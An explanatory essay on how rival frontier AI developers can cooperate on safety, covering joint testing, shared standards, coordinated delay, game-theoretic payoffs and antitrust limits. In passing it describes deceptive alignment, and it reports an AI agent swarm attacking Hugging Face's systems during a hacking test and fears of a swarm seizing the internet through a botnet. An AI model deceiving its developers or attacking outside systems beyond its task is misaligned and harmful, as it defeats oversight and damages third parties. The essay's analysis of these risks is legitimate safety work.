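# Cooperation among AI developers on safety: narrow joint testing, common standards and the limits set by antitrust law

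## Forms of cooperation and the basic legal terms

Cooperation among AI developers on safety includes any arrangement in which companies competing to build the most capable AI models work together to address the dangers of those models. The loosest form is one company telling another about a flaw it has found, and the tightest is a whole industry agreeing to pause training new models. Because the companies are rivals, antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, limits what they may agree on.

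The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two lists show roughly who they are. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials discussed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal safety controls, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia chiefly sells chips to the others. Neither list includes a Chinese company, but many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. A Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest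 problem* put the best open-weight models only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models in September 2026. An agreement among the American companies alone would therefore leave out close competitors.

Safety work takes time, which can put a developer behind its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this can lead to a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to get ahead, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and they all end in much the same positions as before, with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they have not raced to the bottom. According to the paper, the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum level of safety. Those pressures are weaker for AI, since buyers can hardly judge how safe a model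 is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A minimum standard agreed among developers could partly make up for this. The argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not.

Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the prospect of an AI Three Mile Island (the American reactor accident of 1979), a disaster that would make the public lose trust in the industry. Even a careful company would suffer from another's accident, so each has a stake in the others' safety, though each also has a reason to free-ride by leaving the others to pay for prevention. Still, in September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate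 on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

### Five forms of cooperation

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do one specific harmful thing, such as help a novice (someone without laboratory training) make a pathogen. In the hypothetical case used here, Developer A and Developer B each have a model that might give this help. The forms of cooperation differ in how much A and B owe each other, regardless of what the test contains.

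Sharing safety findings is the form of cooperation that binds developers least. One developer might tell another that its model gave novices more help than expected, or that a safeguard against such help failed. Felstead distinguishes sharing incidents and near misses from exchanging methods and metrics, but in both cases the recipient learns where to look and remains free to do nothing.

In joint testing, A and B test each other's models, or each tests its own by a shared method and they compare results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Joint testing helps with the pathogen test because A's testers may try approaches that B's did not think of. But B has to let a competitor's staff work with its model, perhaps with the safeguards off, and the two companies have to agree on who sees the results. These obligations mostly end with the test, and B does not have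 to act on a bad score.

Developers can use a shared test method or danger threshold for many tests. The method sets the tasks, the scoring and how much effort testers put into drawing out the ability being tested, so that different developers' scores are comparable. The threshold is the score at which they would all call a model dangerous. Developers who commit to these shared measures can no longer pick a flattering one after seeing the results. They can agree on a method and still disagree about the threshold, which is partly a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

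A common standard is one set of safety requirements for all developers in an industry, a country or the world. It attaches consequences to crossing the threshold, which has none on its own. In the pathogen example, it might bar developers from selling a model above the threshold until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. A developer that released the model anyway would face a penalty, perhaps the loss of its membership of the scheme or of its insurers' confidence, or a fine if a government backs the standard.

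Even under a common standard, B can carry on as long as B's own model passes. Coordinated delay takes that freedom away. It is an agreement between developers to hold back training or release, up to and including a full pause. Felstead describes a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
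3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards reach certain safety thresholds.

When developer A's model fails the pathogen test, developer B stops as well. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this arrangement. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, each sign up with the same auditor, or be required by law to pause.

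A company can also delay on its own, without binding other developers. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by six weeks as of the end of November 2026, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In the same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would have the effect of a coordinated delay without any agreement between companies.

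The five forms are ordered by how much they bind the developers, not by how much good they do. A tighter form does not require all the looser ones. For example, A and B could agree to stop work without having a shared test, but they would then have trouble deciding when to start again.

### Four dimensions of scope

The scope of cooperation has at least four dimensions: the number of parties, the range of risks, the strength of the commitment and the duration. An arrangement can be small on one and large on another, so the common labels "narrow" and "global" don't fully describe it. Three invented arrangements show how much scope can differ from one dimension to another.

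| Arrangement | Parties | Risks | Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B run the pathogen test on each other's models | Two | One | Give access and report results | A few weeks |
| Every developer in the world publishes its pathogen-test score before each release | All | One | Publish a number | No end date |
| A and B halt all frontier training | Two | All | Stop work | 60 days |

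The duty to publish a score applies worldwide, but its subject is narrow and it is quite weak. The two-company halt is the most drastic of the three and has an end date. The term "narrow cooperation" is best kept for joint activity with few parties, one risk and a stated purpose.

These dimensions matter because they affect whether an agreement holds. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) draws on the history of arms control, where agreements tend to succeed when there is a clear line between what they prohibit and what they permit, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when each state can check that the others comply, and when the agreement needs few states to work. A single pathogen test between two companies has a clear scope and few parties, but the analogy is drawn from states and weapons. An agreement is also easier to keep if it needs only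 two parties to work, but one that simply has two may leave the danger with everyone outside it.

### Coordination problems and collective-action problems

Whether A and B keep an agreement also depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose the full pathogen test takes a month, and each developer can either finish it or skip it and release early. Each cell in the table below shows A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

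| Collective-action problem | B finishes the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes the test** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips the test** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B finishes, A gets 2 by finishing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by finishing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B, so both skip and get 1 each when they could have got 2 each by finishing. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each gains by defecting. With two players and payoffs in this order, it is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to defect alone (4 here), *R* the reward for joint cooperation (2), *P* the punishment for joint defection (1) and *S* the payoff of the sole cooperator (0).

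Now suppose two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a shared test method or keep their own. Switching takes effort and is worthwhile only if the other developer switches too, because otherwise nobody can compare their scores.

| Coordination problem | B adopts the shared method | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the shared method** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A keeps its own** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

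The payoffs are the same four numbers, taken from *The Stag Hunt*, a forum post on a game of that name in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Here the 4 and the 2 are swapped, so a developer now gains more when both cooperate than when it defects alone. Each developer does best by matching the other, so two outcomes are stable. Either both adopt, or both keep their own methods. The danger is mistrust, and Askell and colleagues give a way to calculate how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from adopting and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from keeping its own method, so A should adopt if *p* is above one third. With the payoffs in the collective-action table, A should not adopt at any value of *p*.

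Stein (1982) argues in *Coordination and collaboration* that, among states, conventions solve coordination problems and enforce themselves, whereas an agreement that each party is tempted to break needs monitoring and some means of securing compliance. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) warns against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model of all cooperation. For AI developers, agreeing on a shared test method looks mostly like a coordination problem, while agreeing to a delay looks mostly like a collective-action problem.

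A penalty can change these payoffs. If any developer that skips the pathogen test incurs a penalty of 3, skipping alone is worth 1 and skipping together −2, so finishing the test becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Consequences in a common standard serve this purpose. Askell and colleagues list more general changes that favor cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from joint cooperation, a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. Repeated dealings also help, since A can respond to B's defection in the next round, but there may be few rounds if AI progresses very fast.

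The level of danger can also affect whether firms race or hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing (roughly, the leader holds back until safety research or its rival catches up) is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, much as in the coordination table.

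Their algebra also shows that two evenly matched firms can earn more when both race than when both pace, a case that neither table covers. This happens when the hazard they face when racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development, *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The firms then have no problem to solve, but the public may still have one, because the model counts only the firms' lost profits and none of the harm to others. The result is theoretical and does not establish which of these conditions holds in the real industry.

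### The basic legal terms

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, is the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition. The most important American provision for cooperation is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements, so a developer that truly decides alone to delay a model is unlikely to breach it.

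Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without considering their justification or benefits. The standard cases are agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Coordinated delay is the form of cooperation most exposed to this rule, because an agreement to hold back models can look like an agreement to limit output. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether coordinated delay counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

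Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and many collaborations pass. But Brundage and colleagues note that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition, so the parties to a joint test would do better to show that the test spread useful know-how or made new products possible.

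Competitively sensitive information is information that would help rivals align their conduct, such as prices, costs, release dates or product plans. Exchanging it can be a legal risk in itself, because rivals who know each other's plans can coordinate without discussing how to do so. In the pathogen example, the score alone is probably harmless, but B's planned release date is competitively sensitive. If the model is still secret, its existence may be sensitive too. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) raises the possibility that fear of regulators led OpenAI and Anthropic to keep to public models in 2025.

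## The case for narrow joint activities

Supporters of narrow cooperation see coordination as a means to an end. They think developers should first name the harm and then look for the smallest agreement that prevents it. In the pathogen example, the harm is a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. If only A's and B's models can give that help, A and B need to agree on how to test those two models and what to do about a bad score, but not on how the world should govern AI in general, which they may never agree on.

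Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, complained in *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022) that people worried about AI had put a lot of effort into getting the big developers to cooperate but had few large successes to show for it. He thought this might be because there was little to coordinate on apart from "the very nebulous goal of improving our general coordination/cooperation capabilities". He recommended "starting with small but nevertheless clear coordination wins" and working up to larger ones. As one such win, he proposed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each commit to monitoring their models for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, and to running experiments to predict when it might appear. He did not ask them to make the commitment highly public or legally binding.

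The premise does not always support a small agreement. If ten developers have models that can help the novice and only A and B make a deal, the novice can still get help with the same pathogen from the other eight. The case for narrow cooperation therefore also depends on the factual claim that a few developers are enough to prevent some serious harms. This is most plausible when a capability is new and only the leading developers have it. Open-weight models follow the leaders closely, so this period may be short.

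### Fewer parties and clauses

Every developer has to accept every clause, so each added developer or clause creates more chances for the deal to fail. Suppose each developer accepts each clause with probability 0.99, and each decision is independent of the others. With *n* developers and *k* clauses, the probability that they all accept every clause is 0.99 to the power *n* × *k*.

| Developers | Clauses | Acceptances needed | Probability of full agreement |
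|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 0.22 |

Hubinger's proposal, with three developers and two commitments, would belong in the top row, where the probability that everyone accepts every clause is 0.94. In the bottom row each developer is almost certain to accept each clause, yet the agreement fails nearly four times out of five. To reach 0.94 there, the probability of each acceptance would have to be about 0.9996.

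These numbers depend heavily on the decisions being independent. If all the developers always make the same decision on each clause, the number of developers stops mattering and ten clauses pass with probability 0.90. If they also accept either all the clauses or none, the figure is 0.99. Real developers are somewhere between full independence and full agreement, and their leaders share some worries. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the assumption that coordinating to limit AI risk is infeasible, and points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

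The calculation also treats every refusal as final, but negotiators can reword or drop a clause that a developer dislikes. With 15 developers, the chance that all of them accept a given clause is 0.86, so dropping the refused clauses would leave between eight and nine of the ten on average. Several clauses also give developers more to trade than a single clause does, because a developer may accept one it dislikes in return for one it wants. Outside pressure, such as a government's threat to legislate, can make all the developers more willing at once. But a large negotiation gives every party a chance to hold out for concessions, which would make the true chance of agreement lower.

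Even a correct figure would give only the chance of reaching an agreement, not how much harm it would prevent. The small agreement is about 4.25 times as likely to be reached as the large one. If the large one would prevent more than about 4.25 times as much harm, it is still the better choice, at least for developers who can attempt only one.

### Shared interests, checks and sensitive information

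On a narrow subject, rivals may want the same result even if they disagree about most other things. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Accidental escalation would have endangered both countries, so the Americans gained from making Soviet weapons safer. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

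Developers have an interest in the safety of each other's models because they share a reputation. Felstead argues that collaboration can strengthen this interest by making each developer invested in the others' commitment to safety. That seems plausible where the risk is a disaster, but less so for ordinary flaws, because a developer may be happy to see a rival's model do badly.

A single test is also fairly easy to check, because B's records can show whether B ran it before release. Askell and colleagues note that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so the other side doesn't know when to respond. A company might even break an agreement unintentionally, because it failed to foresee the results of spending too little on safety. A promise to "develop responsibly" has both problems. But even a narrow agreement can be hard to check. In November 2024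 the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither can easily inspect the other's command system.

With only one test to run, A and B can decide in advance exactly what information they will exchange. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The planes could carry only certified sensors with a predetermined resolution, so each country knew how much the others could see. A and B could set a similar limit by exchanging only scores. Early demonstrations suggest that developers may also be able to run tests in secure environments that keep the test data private.

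Keeping to one test also lowers the legal risk. Felstead thinks that whether a collaboration raises antitrust concerns depends entirely on the details of the agreement, and a test of one capability has fewer details that could raise them. A and B need not discuss prices, customers or release dates. Askell and colleagues distinguish cooperation on safety from an end to competition, since companies can all keep to an agreed level of safety investment and still compete on research. But what the parties agree to matters more than how many clauses it takes, so an agreement between two companies to halt training is legally much riskier than a test method shared by twenty users.

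### Building up to larger agreements

Small agreements may also make larger ones possible. Askell and colleagues write that when one company shows more trust in another, the other should trust it more in return, and that distrust can grow in the same way. They suggest that companies become more open with each other gradually, because this reduces the temptation to defect at any one stage.

Their formula for how much trust is enough shows why a small first step helps. In the earlier coordination table, A should adopt the shared test method if it thinks the probability *p* that B will adopt it is above one third. If the two developers first try the method on a single test, a developer that adopts it alone wastes less effort, so its payoff rises from 0 to, say, 0.5. If the other payoffs stay the same, A's expected payoff from adopting, 4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), exceeds the 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from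 keeping its own method when *p* is above one fifth. The trial therefore requires less trust than the full commitment, and if it goes well, *p* may rise above one third, making the full commitment worthwhile too.

Unfortunately, this doesn't carry over to coordinated delay if delay has the payoffs in the collective-action table. A one-off delay would then hold only if there were a penalty for breaking it, however much trust developers had built through joint tests.

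Hubinger points to a different mechanism, the influence of whoever persuades the developers to cooperate. He cites research on American presidents, whose successes in Congress tend to lead to more successes rather than use up their influence. By analogy, people who get developers to agree on something small should find the next agreement easier to reach. Failure has the opposite effect, so there is reason to start with something that will probably work. But the analogy fits awkwardly with his own proposal. Presidents win in public, and by his account influence grows because other people see it used. A commitment that developers make quietly would impress only the few people who know about it.

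There is at least one precedent for a technical exercise leading to broader agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons, including in the Joint Verification Experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping progress on arms control agreements. Both governments already wanted such agreements, though, so this is better evidence that joint work can help willing parties than that it can make parties willing.

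### Which subjects are safest to share

Askell and colleagues suggest several subjects for joint research, provided that the work is procompetitive, complies with antitrust law and raises no security concerns for the companies. They include common benchmarks, datasets for safety research, and countermeasures against the misuse of synthetic media. Choosing among such subjects requires some way of comparing their risks, and Bucknall and colleagues offer four criteria for cooperation between rival states. They ask whether the work could:

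- advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their harmful abilities;
- improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own;
- expose sensitive information about other strategic technology;
- give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas. Verification mechanisms confirm claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computing resources and software, and evaluations test what a model can do. The table summarizes their assessment.

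| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if the parties verify only claims they already know | Possible, for example about hardware or data-center security | A backdoor could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little need to share any | No direct access to systems, but parties may steer standards to suit themselves |
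| Infrastructure | Possible through reuse, though perhaps marginal | Less likely, since all parties have access | Possible if it builds on national infrastructure | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Indirectly, if developers chase scores | Possible through techniques that improve performance | Depends on the subject (cyberattack is a sensitive one) | Greater if partners get privileged access to models |

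Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the latter two. This complicates the case for narrow activities, because the standard example of one, a joint dangerous-capability test, is an evaluation. Protocols are easier, but developers would also use them to build a common standard, which is a broad activity. A narrow activity can therefore be riskier than a broad one, since joint testing may put one party's staff in contact with the other's model, while a shared protocol leaves each party to do its own work.

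The ranking compares the risks of each area but not the benefits, so it doesn't show which area is best. It also concerns states such as the United States and China. Two American companies have less reason than those states do to fear that a partner will sabotage shared software, and more reason to fear for their commercial secrets.

A draft review of safety practices at AI laboratories, written in early 2024, also treats testing as one of the harder cases. It rates nine practices on how easy they would be to implement, how much they would improve safety, and how much harm collaboration might do. It rates model evaluations as hard to implement, highly beneficial and potentially very harmful, because a test might alert other laboratories to a capability that is dangerous but commercially useful. Alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, get the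 same ratings because they are hard to separate from advances in capability. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful outputs from a model, is rated high for benefit and low for potential harm.

These ratings are one person's subjective judgement, and they aren't entirely consistent. The review's summary puts cybersecurity among the riskier subjects and incident reporting among the safer ones, but its table reverses them. Its practical advice is more useful than the ratings. It recommends that laboratories generally publish their safety practices, but share those on riskier subjects directly with one another or within a more exclusive industry body. On this view, the risks of sharing information about a subject are a reason to keep the number of parties small.

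### Do companies choose the easy topics?

One worry about narrow cooperation is that companies will choose the easiest activities. The review gives this some support. It rated three practices as easy to implement (risk assessments, third-party audits and background checks), and none of them was expected to bring more than a moderate gain in safety. All four practices with a high expected gain were rated medium or hard to implement. The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only public models, although the best time to find a danger is before release. A series of easy successes might do harm if it leads governments to believe that the companies have the problem under control.

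This worry exposes a tension within the narrow view. Developers who name the harm first will choose a subject for its danger, and it will often differ from the one they would choose for its chance of success if they started with clear wins. Hubinger would answer that small wins are steps towards larger ones. That holds only if somebody takes the larger steps, and a company that has already had good publicity from the first step may see little reason to take the second.

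Joint work can require little of developers and still address a serious problem. Deceptive alignment would be among the worst failures a model could have, and Hubinger proposed only that developers look for it and study when it might arise. Finding it wouldn't tell them how to get rid of it. Developers could make such work harder to dismiss by stating in advance which harm it addresses and what they would do after a bad result. If a joint pathogen test returns a bad score and nobody changes their plans, the test has produced information and perhaps some trust, but it hasn't prevented the harm that justified it.

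### Does joint safety work spread capabilities?

Some work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve both its safety and its performance. In testing, the main danger comes from elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. So if one developer's testers show another developer a better way to draw out a model's knowledge of biology, the second developer may learn how to get more out of its own model in general. A scored test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

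How much this matters depends on who is cooperating. Two leading developers probably know many of the same techniques already, so neither is likely to gain much on the other, but a developer further behind could learn a lot. Even when no developer gains on another, the work may still advance the frontier. Bucknall and colleagues note that this can be a reason not to do a piece of research even alone, so it isn't only an argument against cooperation.

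Companies could partly solve this problem by sharing tools and keeping their techniques private. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on the software for running evaluations would probably avoid the risks of sharing evaluation methods. A and B could then run the pathogen test on common software and exchange only their scores. But if B reported a low score, A couldn't tell whether B's model was safe or its testers were bad at elicitation. An outside tester could apply the same techniques to both models and report only the results. That would make the scores comparable without teaching either company the other's methods, but A and B would have to trust the tester with their models.

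## The case for common standards

Suppose the outside tester correctly finds that B's model fails the pathogen test. B still faces the same competition as before. If it holds the model back for repairs, its customers can go to A, or to four other developers that never took part. Supporters of common standards think narrow cooperation fails at this point. The pressure to release comes from what each developer stands to gain or lose, which a test score alone doesn't change. With the payoffs in the collective-action table, a developer that does better by skipping the test also does better by ignoring the result.

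At least one leading company describes its own position in much the same way. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, quotes it as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a verifiable way. A company in that position is already convinced of the danger without another test. It needs to know that its rivals will stop too, and it can't learn that from a deal with only one of them.

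Developers sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Both delays are short, however, and a developer that stopped for a year to fix a problem would probably fall behind its competitors.

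The case for common standards also rests on harm to third parties. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, points out that customers' choices don't account for such harm, and that legal liability works only after the event. If any one of several developers can cause a disaster, care by the others doesn't prevent it, so common standards have to cover all of them.

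### Six developers

Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that all six avoid one is 0.98 to the power 6, or 88.6%, which leaves an 11.4% chance of at least one disaster.

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody reduces the risk | 11.4% |
| Three halve their risk | 8.7% |
| Three eliminate their risk | 5.9% |
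| All six halve their risk | 5.9% |

The last two rows of the table are the best argument for breadth. Making three developers perfectly safe would do no more for the public than halving the risk from all six, because the other three would still carry their full risk. Partial coverage still helps. The first three developers to halve their risk reduce total risk by 2.7 percentage points and the next three reduce it by 2.8, so covering half the industry delivers about half the benefit.

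The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that developers are equally dangerous, that their disasters are independent, that the standard halves the risk, and that developers outside the agreement don't change their behavior. Some of these assumptions make a partial agreement look more effective than it would be. For example, careful developers are the most likely to join. If three careful developers each have a 0.5% risk and three careless ones each have a 3.5% risk, the total risk starts at 11.5%. It falls only to 10.8% if the careful three halve their risk, but to 6.6% if the careless three do.

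Outsiders may also speed up to win the customers that members lose. If the three members each halve their 2% risk and the three outsiders each raise theirs to 3%, the gain disappears. The gain can also disappear when the developers' risks share a cause. In the extreme case, where one flaw in a common training method would lead all six to disaster together, the total risk is only 2%, but it stays there until the last developer acts.

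An agreement that covers only some developers is worth having if its members account for a good share of the risk and outsiders don't speed up their own work in response. A shared test that takes a few weeks has a fair chance of meeting the second condition, much better than a long delay, which gives outsiders time to catch up. Even a useful partial agreement can eventually do harm if it removes the pressure for a full one.

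### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 on his blog. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

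The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that nobody yet has the tools to set its pace deliberately. Their one request was for the U.S. government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that this is not a call for a stop or a pause.

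The statement requests tools and binds nobody, so the signatures are weak evidence that any company would slow down. But they may have changed what the companies believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". If company A sees company B's senior scientists on a public list, it could come to think B is more likely to cooperate. Like trust built through joint tests, this helps companies agree on shared methods much more than it helps them slow down.

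### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which had sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

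By pacing, Amodei means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for companies to align and safeguard their models and for outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He doesn't mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

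1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

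Embedding evaluators in a company is a narrow step because one company and one evaluator can take it for a stated purpose, though the evaluators would look at more than one risk. Anthropic committed to it at once. Amodei said the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the permissions of internal risk staff, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators also matter to the rest of the plan, because without them each developer would have little more than its rivals' word that they were keeping to an agreed pace.

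Coordination among democratic countries combines a common standard with something close to coordinated delay, and Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for the legally difficult parts. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

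The last step of the plan is global and has four levels, according to The New Indian Express, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The bioweapons ban would involve rival powers but cover a single harm, so even the global part of the plan starts narrowly. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers agreement on a global pause "unlikely".

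Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that legislation contain at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

### How the other chief executives replied

Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also thought shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety would lead to better outcomes.

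Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right" in response to Dario Amodei's essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that its details still needed work. He linked it to DeepMind's proposal for an industry-wide standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

The New Indian Express reports that a month earlier, in August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Nvidia and SpaceXAI each phoned the president to oppose a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's plan therefore seems inconsistent with his call to the president.

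None of the endorsements named a rate of progress, so a common standard would have to specify one. Altman's promise on evaluators was the most concrete part of the replies, because outsiders can see whether he keeps it. Google later released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This doesn't contradict Hassabis, since Amodei's idea of pacing allows new models, but it shows how little a company gives up by endorsing an unspecified pace.

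### Speed and immature science

Critics of broad agreements say they take too long, and Amodei partly agrees. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If his forecast of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a treaty that takes years to negotiate will come too late for the danger that prompted it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work.

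Suppose three of the six developers could halve their risk today, while an agreement for all six to do so would take two years, with nothing done in the meantime. Over four years, both plans carry a 30.4% risk of at least one disaster. The smaller agreement carries less risk over any shorter period, and the larger one over any longer period. Starting with three developers and extending the agreement to all six after two years lowers the four-year risk to 26.1%, provided that the first agreement doesn't delay the second.

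Moving fast also raises the risk that a standard will lock in immature science. Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency rules, arguing that the risks weren't yet clear enough for precise regulation. Precise rules are still hard to set. Anthropic now bars a newly trained frontier model from helping to build later models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, whereas Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The proposed figure is at least four times the company's own, so it seems unlikely that anyone knows the right one.

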